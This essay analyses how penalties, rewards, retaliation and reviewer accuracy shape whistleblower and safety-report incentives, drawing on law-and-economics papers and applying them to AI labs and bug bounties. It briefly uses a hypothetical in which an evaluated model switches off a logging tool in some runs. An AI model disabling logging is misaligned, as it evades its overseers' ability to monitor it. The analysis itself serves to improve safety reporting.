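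Ercole derives the same condition for hospital whistleblowers. *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) shows that the condition also describes the choice to bring a lawsuit, with the plaintiff's trial costs in place of P. If managers reject every report, p is zero and the condition fails whenever reporting has any downside for the reporter. Ercole therefore judges a protection policy by how many investigations uphold a report rather than by how many reports arrive.

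### Keeping honest reporters while deterring liars

A penalty can also be too small. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models a company that decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what the company does and decides whether to file a case, which may be true or invented. A court convicts or acquits the company, sometimes wrongly. The employee receives a reward R after a conviction and pays a penalty f after an acquittal.

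Without retaliation, the employee files if the odds of success, p/(1 − p), exceed f/R. A penalty therefore deters liars and keeps honest reporters only if f/R lies between the odds that a false report succeeds and the odds that a true one does.

In an invented example, reviewers uphold 70 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones. The odds of being upheld are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, for a true report and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for a false one. If the reward R is $10,000, the penalty must be above about $1,111 to deter false reports and below about $23,333 to keep true reports worth making. The table also includes a $1 million fine for a lab that the reviewers find guilty.

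| Penalty | Who reports | Extra fines a lab can expect if it breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,111 | Everyone, including liars | $600,000 |
| $1,111 to $23,333 | Only people with a true case | $700,000 |
| Above $23,333 | Nobody | $0 |

If an employee reports a guilty lab, the lab has a 70 percent chance of a fine, so it can expect to lose $700,000. If liars also report innocent labs, an innocent lab can expect to lose $100,000, so obeying the rules saves a lab only $600,000. If nobody reports, a lab can break the rules without risking a fine, because in this model nobody else is checking.

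As a rule of thumb for cases without retaliation, Buccirossi and colleagues suggest making the penalty equal to the reward. A reporter then needs a better than even chance of success to expect a gain from reporting. This works because the model assumes courts get each kind of case right more than half the time.

AI safety reports may not meet that assumption. If reviewers can reproduce a real flaw only 40 percent of the time, an honest reporter facing a $10,000 reward and a $10,000 penalty loses $2,000 on average by filing. The expected loss is even larger for warnings about unlikely disasters. If reviewers uphold a warning only when the disaster happens, someone who correctly estimates the danger at 2 percent will stay silent at any penalty above about $204, given the same reward.

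### Why accuracy helps when other changes may not

Raising the reward attracts honest reporters and liars alike, and raising the penalty deters both. Better protection from retaliation also makes reporting more attractive to both. (A summary table in the 2017 paper gives the opposite effect for protection, but this contradicts the paper's own formulas.)

Changing the standard of proof has a similar drawback because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The next table continues the example with a $10,000 reward and no retaliation.

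| Reviewing | True reports upheld | False reports upheld | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 10% | $1,111 to $23,333 |
| Stricter standard of proof | 55% | 3% | $309 to $12,222 |
| Looser standard of proof | 85% | 30% | $4,286 to $56,667 |
| More accurate | 80% | 5% | $526 to $40,000 |

Penalties of $3,000 and $15,000 both work under the original standard. Under the stricter standard, the $15,000 penalty deters honest reporters as well as liars, and under the looser one, the $3,000 penalty no longer deters liars. Any penalty that works under the original standard still works when reviewers become more accurate, because true reports then succeed more often and false ones less often. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy is the only policy with unambiguously good effects on the reporter's incentives.

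Accuracy costs money, which an AI lab might spend on more reruns or on giving reviewers access to the original logs. The same model suggests that a lab with poor reviewers should be slow to combine large rewards with large penalties, since it can't be confident where the workable range lies.

### How retaliation lowers the ceiling

With retaliation included, the largest penalty that an honest reporter will tolerate is:

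(pR − P) / (1 − p)

In the original example, an honest reporter can expect $7,000 in rewards on average. If retaliation costs $4,000, that leaves $3,000, and the penalty ceiling falls from $23,333 to $10,000. Each dollar of retaliation lowers the ceiling by about $3.33, because the reporter always suffers the retaliation but pays the penalty only 30 percent of the time.

A liar can expect only $1,000 in rewards, so $4,000 of retaliation is enough to deter them without a penalty. But retaliation is a poor way to deter lying because it hits honest reporters and liars every time, whereas a penalty hits liars 90 percent of the time and honest reporters 30 percent of the time. A lab that stops retaliation may then need a modest penalty.

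If retaliation costs an honest reporter $7,000, it cancels their expected reward. They then gain nothing by reporting even when the penalty f is zero, so any positive penalty will drive them out.

Raising R to $100,000 brings honest reporters back and raises the largest penalty they will accept to $210,000. It also attracts liars, who can now expect $10,000 in rewards and only $7,000 in losses from retaliation. The program needs a penalty above about $3,333 to deter them.

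A smaller increase would avoid that problem. With retaliation at $7,000, any reward between $10,000 and $70,000 attracts honest reporters and still leaves liars with nothing to gain, so the program needs no penalty. Buccirossi and colleagues also give a safe rule here: set the reward (R) at the penalty plus twice the retaliation (f + 2P). With a $1,000 penalty, the reward would be $15,000.

### Reporters who are unsure

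The employee in this model knows whether the company is guilty. The calculation below extends the model to someone like the evaluator who reported the logging-tool failures, who does not know whether she has found a real danger.

Let q be the reporter's confidence that the danger is real. The reviewer upholds 70 percent of reports about real dangers and 10 percent of the rest, so the chance that her report is upheld is 0.1 + 0.6q. The table assumes a $10,000 reward and shows how confident she must be before filing pays.

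| Penalty | Confidence needed without retaliation | Confidence needed with $4,000 of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Any | 50% |
| $2,000 | 11% | 67% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 83% |
| $10,000 | 67% | 100% |

A penalty just below the $10,000 ceiling would therefore keep reporters who are certain but drive away nearly everyone with honest doubts. Many early warnings about AI come from people with such doubts. A penalty near the bottom of the workable range would drive away far fewer of them and still deter liars.

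### Why the best penalty may be above zero

Polinsky and Rubinfeld argue for having some penalty, even if every penalty drives away some honest people. They show that if losing plaintiffs pay nothing, a court system can always add a penalty and raise the award so that defendants face the same deterrence with less spending on trials.

In their example, two people are equally likely to suffer an injury. One would have a 30 percent chance of winning a lawsuit and the other an 80 percent chance. A trial costs each side $20,000. With a $100,000 award and no penalty, both would sue. Each injury then costs the person who caused it $75,000 on average, including $20,000 for the trial, and the two sides together spend $40,000 on the trial.

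If the award rises to $174,000 and losing plaintiffs must pay $46,000, the weaker plaintiff wins an average of $52,200 and pays an average of $32,200. That leaves $20,000, exactly the cost of the trial, so one more dollar of penalty is enough to keep them out of court. The stronger plaintiff still sues, and expects $110,000 after costs instead of $60,000. An injury still costs the person who caused it an average of $75,000, but average spending on trials falls by half.

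The larger award is essential. If the court had added the $46,000 penalty but left the award at $100,000, the injurer's average cost would have fallen to $45,400. A bounty program that penalizes failed reports without paying more for good ones would likewise save on triage but give companies less reason to fix their systems.

Everyone who could sue in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model has suffered a real injury, including the plaintiff with the 30 percent chance of winning. They suggest that chances might differ because some people kept a receipt and others did not. The penalty therefore removes true claims that are hard to prove, which makes the argument awkward to apply to safety reporting.

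That may be acceptable if the only aim is to make injurers pay enough on average, but a safety program also needs the information in each report. A bigger reward for a tester who found a privacy flaw does not reveal an unrelated danger that another tester could not prove. The case for a positive penalty is strongest when weak reports are worthless or repeat what stronger ones contain.

### When larger rewards cause trouble

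In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) asks how large a reward must be to deter lawbreaking. The reward must be larger if the whistleblower stands to lose more, so young employees at a start-up may need a larger one than car workers close to retirement. It must also be larger if true reports often fail.

Givati also finds that rewards should rise when false reports are more likely to succeed. Successful false reports weaken a company's incentive to obey the law, and a bigger reward can restore it by encouraging true reports more than false ones. With the success rates used above, another $1,000 of reward is worth $700 on average to an honest reporter but only $100 to a liar.

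In Givati's formal model, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), if the risk of false reports is very high, the reward needed would be so large that it would probably produce false reports, so the best policy is to offer no reward. The same is true if the whistleblower would lose too much by reporting. Society then tolerates the violation because preventing it is too expensive. That conclusion is hard to accept if the violation could cause a catastrophe.

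Beri and Baker apply this work to AI. They expect whistleblowers to lose a lot personally, because they may give up very well-paid careers in an industry where many people know each other. They therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the fine than US financial regulators do, unless the fines are already large enough to make up for these losses.

Large rewards can also lead managers to tell employees less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. The manager shares the information when the reward is moderate but keeps quiet when it is very large, for fear that the worker will go to a regulator, so both reporting and repairs decline. This result is theoretical and matters less for AI evaluators who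 find defects themselves, but a lab could still respond to large rewards by giving fewer people access to test results.

Guilty managers can also pay employees to keep quiet. Buccirossi and colleagues extend their model to cover this, and their formula implies that a penalty makes silence cheaper to buy. An honest employee who can expect $7,000 from reporting won't keep quiet for less than that. If a failed report carries a $10,000 penalty, the expected gain falls to $4,000, and so does the price of silence. If such deals cost nothing to arrange, only a reward larger than the company's fine would prevent them.

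Beri and Baker want the reward to be smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit. No reward satisfies both conditions. Buccirossi and colleagues would instead stop requiring whistleblowers to report internally first, because guilty managers learn from an internal report whom to pay.

#### Evidence from bug bounties

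Google raised R in its main bug bounty program in July 2024, when it increased the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The program received about 13 more valid bugs a month (an increase of roughly 37 percent), and bugs from reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.

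The rewards may not have caused the whole increase, though the evidence is stronger for bugs in Google's most sensitive systems. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive. Existing testers also shifted toward more valuable bugs. The study can't show whether the higher rewards attracted more false reports, because it counted only valid bugs.

A larger reward may not fully make up for rules that deter testers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models expert testers who join a program only if they expect their earnings to outweigh the burden of taking part. That burden might be the time needed to build a working demonstration of each flaw, or the risk that a reviewer wrongly rejects a valid report. In the paper's main example, a heavier burden cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9 if the bounty stays the same.

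The paper also models a company that adjusts its bounty to suit the rules. When the cost of taking part rises, the company raises its bounty by about 13 percent, but the number of experts still falls from 15 to about 6 and the company ends up worse off. Criminals looking for the same flaws don't use the platform, so they avoid the extra cost.

These numbers come from chosen parameters, and the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of stricter rules. The model still supports the case for accuracy. Oyama and colleagues find that a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than a barrier every tester must overcome, as long as the filter rarely rejects good work.

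### An extension to unpaid employees

Most of this theory assumes that a successful reporter receives money. An employee who reports to her own lab usually gets none, and her main gain may be moral. The published models don't include the following extension, which replaces R with M, the sum of money that would matter to her as much as seeing the danger fixed.

Suppose M is $20,000, retaliation would cost her $7,000, and she thinks the lab is 70 percent likely to act on a true report. She would tolerate a penalty of up to about $23,333. If she comes to believe that the lab is only 35 percent likely to act, her expected moral gain falls to $7,000, which equals the cost of retaliation, and she would no longer tolerate any penalty. Losing trust in the reviewers can therefore stop her from reporting even if the penalty and the retaliation stay the same.

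Some people also value having spoken up, whether or not anyone listens. That value offsets part of P and may exceed it, which would explain why some employees report even when they expect to fail. A lab shouldn't count on this, since it can't measure how much each person values speaking up, and its staff will differ widely.

Without a cash reward, nobody can lie to collect one, so the original reason for a penalty largely disappears. Other bad motives remain, and at least a third of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers seemed to act partly out of a grudge, although a person with a grudge may still be right. M also doesn't distinguish careful reporters from careless ones, because a sincere person who skipped the checks may care just as much about the danger.

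Paying employees to report would strengthen their financial incentive but might weaken their moral one. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on this, but still favor rewards overall.

### Risk aversion and limited wealth

Buccirossi and colleagues assume that people are risk neutral, as do Polinsky and Rubinfeld. Someone who is risk neutral values a certain $7,000 the same as a 70 percent chance of $10,000. Most people would prefer the certain money, and a possible loss is more frightening to someone with few savings.

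A standard way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. In the original example, with a $10,000 reward, a 70 percent chance of success and no retaliation, the ceiling for a risk-neutral reporter was $23,333. Under this assumption, it falls to about $14,700 for someone with $30,000 in savings and about $8,000 for someone with $10,000.

A flat $10,000 penalty would therefore keep well-paid lab engineers and drive away independent testers with the same evidence. Risk aversion also lowers the smallest penalty that deters liars, but by much less in dollars. For a liar with $10,000 in savings, that penalty falls from $1,111 to about $740. A program with many poorer reporters should therefore choose a penalty near the bottom of the range.

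Limited wealth causes a different problem when rewards are very large, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose R is $1 million and retaliation costs $7,000. Deterring liars would take a penalty of about $103,000. A liar with $20,000 can pay only that much, so a false report still earns them about $75,000 on average.

Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programs with high rewards need criminal penalties for fabrication. A lab or bounty platform can't impose criminal penalties, so it has reason to keep rewards moderate or rely on better checking. Polinsky and Rubinfeld reject making awards and penalties as large as possible, though their argument implies this if taken literally, because of fairness and the burden of risk.

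A criminal penalty requires a second trial to decide whether the employee fabricated the report. Buccirossi and colleagues also model this trial, which greatly widens the range of penalties that deter liars without driving out honest reporters. Suppose the second trial wrongly convicts 5 percent of honest reporters whose cases failed and correctly convicts 60 percent of liars. With a $10,000 reward and no retaliation, the penalty can then be anywhere from about $1,850 to $467,000, because an honest reporter now has only a 1.5 percent chance of paying it. Penalizing reporters for carelessness, rather than for losing the case, could protect careful reporters in a similar way. Neither change would help a reporter who faces $7,000 of retaliation for a $10,000 reward, since she has nothing to gain from filing even with no penalty.

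## Whether to penalize being wrong, being careless or lying

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a reporter pays a penalty whenever a report fails. A program can instead base the penalty on how carefully the reporter worked, or on whether they lied. Courts face a similar choice between strict liability and negligence in accident cases.

### How the two rules work for accidents

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used the example of drivers who may hit pedestrians. Drivers decide both how carefully and how much to drive. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care never have to pay for accidents, so they take due care. They then consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how much to drive, so they drive too much, because even careful drivers sometimes injure someone. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they weigh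 the benefit of each trip against the harm it may do.

In symbols, let x be the driver's care, y the miles driven, a(x, y) the driver's benefit after the cost of taking care, and l(x) the expected harm per mile. Society is best off when the driver chooses x and y to maximize:

a(x, y) − y·l(x)

A strictly liable driver pays y·l(x), so the driver does best by maximizing exactly this sum. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes the required care doesn't pay y·l(x) and so chooses the mileage that maximizes a(x, y) alone.

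Courts could solve the problem by treating mileage as part of due care, but they would then have to decide how far each person should drive, and Shavell doubts that they could. A negligence rule has the same weakness for anything else the standard of care leaves out. If a bounty program defined care as rerunning a prompt several times and didn't mention searching for earlier reports, the rule would give testers no reason to check whether their report is a duplicate.

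Shavell also considers accidents that victims can help to prevent. No liability rule then gives both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. A company that receives reports is in the victim's position, and it can prevent many mistakes by writing clear scope rules or sharing logs. If it collects a penalty for every wrong report, it has less reason to do either. A program with a strict rule should therefore consider sending the money elsewhere, such as to a fund for better triage.

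### Why reporting differs from driving

In Shavell's model, the driver gets the benefits of driving, but a good safety report mostly benefits people other than the reporter, so a different rule is better.

Suppose a tester could file several careful reports a month. After accounting for the cost of her time, she gains $500 from the first, $300 from the second and $100 from the third, but would lose $100 on a fourth and $300 on a fifth. Half of her reports are wrong, and each wrong one takes up $400 of reviewers' time, so a report costs the reviewers $200 on average.

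A careful reporter pays nothing under a negligence rule, so she files three reports. If a strict rule makes her pay $400 for each wrong report, filing costs her an average of $200 per report, and she files only two.

If her reports are useless to everyone else, the right number is two, as Shavell's analysis predicts. But if each report is also worth an average of $350 to the company's customers, other people gain $150 from each one after the cost of triage. That is more than the $100 she would lose by filing a fourth report, so the right number is four. She files two under the strict rule and three under the negligence rule, and would file the fourth only for a larger reward.

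A strict rule therefore suits submissions that mainly burden reviewers, such as hundreds of copies of the same complaint sent to collect bounties, but is a poor fit for warnings that could protect thousands of strangers. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, also considers who benefits, arguing that the choice between the two rules depends partly on how much an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on other people. *The Domain of Torts* goes further, arguing that the kind of benefit an activity brings determines which liability rules apply.

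Shavell finds that under a negligence rule, courts should generally demand more care than would otherwise be ideal, because this discourages the activity. When reports do more good than harm, the same reasoning implies that a program should demand somewhat less checking than it would if the number of reports were fixed, because each extra requirement drives some reporters away.

### Three rules applied to the same reporters

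Shavell assumes that courts can judge care correctly and at no cost. Reviewers can't, so the invented example below includes their mistakes. It has three kinds of reporter, a reward of $10,000, a penalty of $6,000 and no retaliation.

| | Careful reporter | Careless reporter | Fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the report succeeds | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of preparing it | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
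| Share of wrong reports that reviewers judge careless | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of wrong reports that reviewers prove to be lies | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With no penalty, a careful reporter expects $4,000 in rewards and spends $1,000, for a gain of $3,000. Under a strict rule, the 60 percent who fail each lose $6,000. That averages $3,600 across all careful reporters and turns the expected gain into a loss of $600. Under a negligence rule, reviewers penalize only 5 percent of those failures, so the average penalty is $180. The next table gives the expected gain or loss per report for all three kinds of reporter.

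| Rule | Careful reporter | Careless reporter | Fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +$3,000 | +$900 | +$100 |
| Strict | −$600 | −$4,500 | −$5,780 |
| Negligence | +$2,820 | −$2,880 | −$5,192 |
| Knowledge | +$3,000 | +$900 | −$2,840 |

The strict rule drives out everyone, including careful reporters. The knowledge rule deters fabricators but leaves careless reporters with $900 each. Only the negligence rule keeps careful reporters and deters the other two groups.

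Under a knowledge rule, anyone who can send reports in bulk does better by not checking them. Ten careless reports cost the same $1,000 to prepare as one careful report, and they bring an expected gain of $900 each, or $9,000 in total. A person who could file only one report would still choose to be careful, because a careful reporter gains more than $900.

#### Changing the size of the penalty

The strict rule fails here partly because the $6,000 penalty is too high. Careful reporters would accept a strict penalty of up to $5,000, and $1,000 is enough to make carelessness unprofitable, so any penalty between the two would work. At $3,000, for example, a careful reporter gains $1,200 and a careless one loses $1,800. A strict rule with a moderate penalty also spares reviewers from judging how careful a reporter was, which may make it the cheaper choice for routine bugs that reviewers can easily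 reproduce.

That option is not available if good reports are hard to prove. If careful reports succeed only 15 percent of the time and nothing else changes, a careful reporter expects to gain only $500 before any penalty.

| Rule | Penalties that work if careful reports succeed 40% of the time | Penalties that work if they succeed 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $1,000 to $5,000 | None |
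| Negligence | About $1,430 to $100,000 | About $1,430 to $11,800 |
| Knowledge | None | None |

A strict penalty now has to stay below about $590 to keep careful reporters, but it still has to exceed $1,000 to deter careless ones, so no strict penalty can do both. The negligence rule can still keep careful reporters while deterring careless ones, and a $6,000 penalty under that rule leaves careful reporters with an expected gain of $245.

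This result depends on how accurately reviewers identify carelessness. With a $6,000 penalty, careful reporters leave if reviewers wrongly judge more than about 10 percent of their failed reports to be careless. A lab that judges complaints about itself could easily exceed that rate. With a $1,500 penalty, careful reporters stay as long as reviewers misjudge fewer than about 39 percent of their failed reports, and careless reporters still lose a little on average. If a program's managers doubt their reviewers' judgment, they should therefore keep the penalty close to the smallest amount that deters carelessness.

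Retaliation that costs more than $2,820 would still drive out careful reporters under the negligence rule, even when they succeed 40 percent of the time.

A negligence rule that works can look unfair to the people who run it. Once careless reporters and fabricators have left, every remaining penalty falls on a careful person. In the original example, 100 careful reports produce 60 failures and 3 mistaken penalties. A manager who reviewed those three cases might conclude that only careful people are being penalized and abolish the penalty, and the careless reporters would then return.

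### When reporters don't know what counts as careful

Programs often require "reasonable" or "sufficient" care, and a reporter has to guess how a reviewer will interpret those words. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this uncertainty can make people either too careless or too careful.

Their model has two opposing effects. A person who takes too many risks may escape punishment, which weakens the incentive to be careful. But each extra precaution also reduces the chance of having to pay anything at all, which strengthens it. Let x be the risk a person takes, L(x) the harm they can expect to cause, and F(x) the chance that a court finds that level of risk unacceptable. A guilty person pays for all the harm. At the ideal level of risk, x*, the direction of the error depends on the sign of:

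[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of punishment rise with risk. People take too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative. They may take too much care even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low, and risk aversion makes them take even more.

Suppose each rerun of a test costs the careful reporter above $200, so her $1,000 of preparation pays for five. If the program says that five reruns are enough, she does five. But suppose it asks only for "reasonable checking", and she thinks reviewers are equally likely to demand any number from one to ten. Each rerun then cuts the chance that they will call her careless by 10 percentage points.

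Under the vague standard, a reporter with a 60 percent chance of failure and a $6,000 penalty saves an average of $360 with each $200 rerun, so she does all ten and spends $2,000. She can afford that, but a reporter whose chance of success is 15 percent rather than 40 percent can't. The second reporter would gain $500 on average under a clear standard of five reruns, but she would lose at least $500 on average under the vague one, so she stays silent.

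The simplest remedy is to publish a list of the checks that count as enough. Calfee and Craswell also suggest a penalty that starts at zero and rises with the shortfall. A fixed penalty treats a reporter who is one rerun short the same as one who did none, so reporters have a strong incentive to do extra checks to be sure of meeting the standard. A penalty that rises from zero removes that incentive, at least for risk-neutral reporters.

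With a penalty of $600 for each missing rerun, the stronger reporter in the example would do five reruns and expect to pay $540 in penalties. Her total cost would fall from $2,000 to $1,540. The weaker reporter would still lose about $200 by filing, so a graduated penalty only partly substitutes for a clear standard.

A program that can't write a precise standard could ask for less care than it wants, since Calfee and Craswell find that relaxing a vague standard usually reduces excessive care. A program has another reason to make its standard clear if its reviewers concentrate on the worst-looking reports, because *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law (2017)* finds that legal uncertainty harms risk-neutral firms when larger breaches are more likely to trigger enforcement.

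### What whistleblower laws ask reporters to believe

Whistleblower laws rarely fine people for being wrong. They usually decide who keeps legal protection.

The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who had reasonable grounds for their report, a test that resembles a negligence rule. However, it requires member states to penalize only people who knowingly report false information. The directive therefore does not require any official penalty for a sincere reporter who checked nothing, but it does not protect them from their employer either. In practice, this reporter faces a negligence rule under which the employer decides the penalty.

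Another common phrase, "good faith", is less clear, because it can describe either a person's belief or their motive. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally required most whistleblowers both to have a reasonable belief and to act in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reasonably believed her allegations could still fail the good-faith test if her main motive was personal antagonism. An employer could therefore defeat a whistleblower's claim by attacking her motives, even if her report was accurate.

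Parliament removed good faith as a condition of protection in 2013, but a tribunal can still cut a whistleblower's compensation by up to 25 percent if they acted in bad faith. Parliament also required workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest, which was meant to exclude purely private disputes about employment contracts.

Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to ignore motive altogether, because employers often use evidence of mixed motives to defeat valid claims. This makes sense for safety reports, since a tester who resents a company may search harder for its flaws, and a data leak harms customers whatever the tester's motive. Motive may still help a reviewer decide whether to trust a claim that nobody can check, but it matters little when the reviewer can reproduce the flaw.

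American whistleblower laws set the standard for protected reports in several ways. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, list examples that cover dangers as well as breaches of law. The federal law for government employees requires the whistleblower to "reasonably believe" there is a substantial and specific danger. A law for railroad workers protects those who report a hazardous condition "in good faith", and Illinois requires a "good faith belief". They suggest the wording of the law for government employees as a model for California.

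The table shows how the main tests would treat four kinds of reporter if a court applied them literally.

| Test | Careful but wrong | Sincere but careless | Careful and accurate, but spiteful | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Reasonable belief | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Reasonable belief and good motive (Britain before 2013) | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

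Reasonable belief is the best general standard of the three for deciding who should be safe from a penalty. It protects careful people when they are wrong and gives others a reason to check before they report. It also depends only on what the reporter knew when filing, so later events can't make a reasonable report unreasonable. The evaluator in the logging-tool example had solid grounds for concern, even though reviewers could barely reproduce what she saw.

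Britain's Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a whistleblower's belief can be reasonable and still be wrong. A lecturer thought a colleague had committed a crime, and the court said he could be protected even if the facts he believed did not amount to one. An AI evaluator who misreads a new safety law may need the same protection.

A program does not have to penalize everyone who fails this test. It could fine people who lie, warn careless reporters before penalizing them, and leave everyone else alone.

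### Florida's experiment with making losers pay

There is little direct evidence on how penalties affect AI safety reports, but Florida once had a rule for medical malpractice lawsuits that came close to penalizing people just for being wrong. In most American courts, each side pays its own lawyers, but for medical injuries that occurred between July 1980 and late 1985, Florida made the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. A patient who sued a doctor and lost had to pay even if they had been honest and careful.

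Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that under the loser-pays rule, patients won more often at trial, juries awarded more on average, and out-of-court settlements were larger. They concluded that the claims reaching settlement or trial must have been of higher quality. Patients also dropped 54 percent of their lawsuits after the initial exchange of evidence, compared with 44 percent without the rule.

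These figures are hard to interpret because juries make awards only in cases that don't settle, and the loser-pays rule affects which cases settle. A rise in the average award could reflect a different mix of trials, even if the underlying claims were no better. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that relies on strong assumptions.

Helland and Yoon (2014) tried to avoid those assumptions in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*. They used Florida's records of malpractice claims closed between 1976 and 1989 to calculate the largest and smallest effects that any plausible selection of cases could produce. Even at the low end of that range, the median jury award and the average settlement rose. The evidence on the median settlement was weaker, and they found no clear change in the cost of defending a case.

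The improvement in trial awards came mainly from the lower 85 percent of payments, while the rise in settlements came from the largest ones. When Helland and Yoon allowed for selection at more than one stage, the improvement in trial awards remained, but the rise in settlements did not hold under the most extreme assumptions. The abstract of the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, mentions the rise in settlements but not the rise in jury awards.

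Florida's results suggest that a penalty for losing can discourage weak claims. They can't show how many deserving patients it also discouraged, because the data include only claims that were filed. A patient with a real injury but a missing medical record would have had good reason not to file, and the absence of such claims would have made the remaining cases look stronger on average.

The rule also rewarded strong claims, because a patient who won no longer had to pay a lawyer. Suppose a patient sues for $100,000 and each side spends $20,000. A patient with a 25 percent chance of winning expects to gain $5,000 if each side pays its own costs, but to lose $5,000 if the loser pays both sides' costs. For a patient with an 80 percent chance, the expected gain rises from $60,000 to $72,000. In Helland and Yoon's basic model, when both sides have equal costs, the rule helps anyone whose chance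 of winning is above 50 percent.

An AI lab that copied only Florida's penalty would lose that benefit. To copy Florida's approach fully, it would also have to reimburse reporters for the time and computing power they spent on reports that proved correct.

Companies might not like the result. Florida's doctors had campaigned for the loser-pays rule, but by 1985 they were pressing to repeal it. Their association complained that the rule had greatly increased legal spending, and cited a doctor who faced a multimillion-dollar bill for a patient's lawyers.

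### Penalties that depend on how badly a report fails

A program can also base the penalty on how far a report falls short. In *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, Bebchuk and Chang (1994) observe that someone who loses a lawsuit by a wide margin is less likely to have believed in it than someone who loses narrowly. A court could therefore make losers pay the other side's fees only when their case was very weak. Similarly, American federal courts can already punish frivolous filings under Rule 11.

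Bebchuk and Chang model a lawsuit in which the plaintiff knows how strong the case is, but the court sees that strength with a random error. The court finds for the plaintiff if the case appears above a certain line. Bebchuk and Chang show that if fees depend only on who wins, some people with bad cases will usually sue or some with good cases will stay away. Adding a second line, below which the loser pays, can often prevent both.

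In an invented version for safety reports, reviewers score each report from 0 to 100 and uphold those above 50. Their score can be up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The reporter knows the true score. Preparing a report costs $1,000, and the reward is $5,000.

| When the reporter pays $6,000 | Lowest true score at which filing pays |
|---|---|
| Never | 38 |
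| Whenever the report fails | About 55 |
| Only when the reviewers' score is below 40 | 50 |

With no penalty, people file reports that don't deserve to succeed, hoping reviewers will overrate them. If every failure is penalized, people with true scores between 50 and 55 stay silent even though their reports deserve to succeed. Under the third rule, people file all the reports that deserve to succeed and no others, because someone with a true score of 50 has a 50 percent chance of the reward and a 25 percent chance of the penalty, and so expects to break even.

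A smaller, flat penalty for every failed report could draw the same line, at $3,000 in this example. But the margin rule creates a larger difference in expected payoff between reporters on either side of that line. A reporter with a true score of 60 expects to gain $2,750 under the margin rule, because reviewers can never score the report below 40, but only $2,000 under the flat penalty. A reporter with a true score of 40 expects to lose $2,750 instead of $2,000. The margin rule therefore gives good reporters more room to absorb retaliation or other losses that the program failed to anticipate.

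The margin rule also spares reviewers from finding out what the reporter did before filing, which a negligence rule would require. HackerOne uses a rough version of the margin rule in its reputation scores, since a tester loses more points for spam than for a report marked "not applicable".

Large rewards can make the rule ineffective. If the reward in the example were above $14,000, someone with a true score of 50 would file even if they were certain to pay the penalty, and so would some people with worse reports. The program also needs to know roughly how large its reviewers' errors are.

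That second requirement is the main difficulty for AI safety, because reviewers can badly misjudge behavior that appears only occasionally. Suppose the evaluator's model does switch off the logging tool in 1.5 percent of runs. If reviewers repeat the test 100 times, they have a 22 percent chance of never seeing it happen. Her report would then appear to have no support, and a program that judged the margin only by its own reruns would penalize her as if she had made it up.

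Reviewers can reduce this risk by running the test more times before considering a penalty. With 300 runs, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 1 percent. They should also include the evaluator's logs in the score, since six recorded failures are evidence even if nobody can reproduce them.

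## What whistleblower reward programs show about false reports

American whistleblower programs offer very large rewards and hardly ever penalize an honest mistake. If large rewards attract a great many bad reports, these programs should be receiving them. The best documented program is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets.

### How the SEC treats a wrong tip

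Anyone who knows of a possible breach of securities law can send the SEC a tip. To qualify for a reward, the sender must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie can be a crime. If the tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). People whose tips don't lead to a successful case get no reward, but they aren't penalized for that.

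The program's eligibility rule, *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), bars whistleblowers from receiving an award if they knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the SEC. The rule also covers their other dealings with the agency, although the SEC can waive it in the public interest.

The SEC can also bar people from the award program permanently. Once a case succeeds, people who think their tips contributed to it apply for a share of the money. The SEC can bar anyone who makes three applications that are frivolous or have no plausible link to the case, or who knowingly makes one false statement. Applicants can respond to a proposed bar in writing, and they have 30 days to withdraw their first few bad applications without having them counted.

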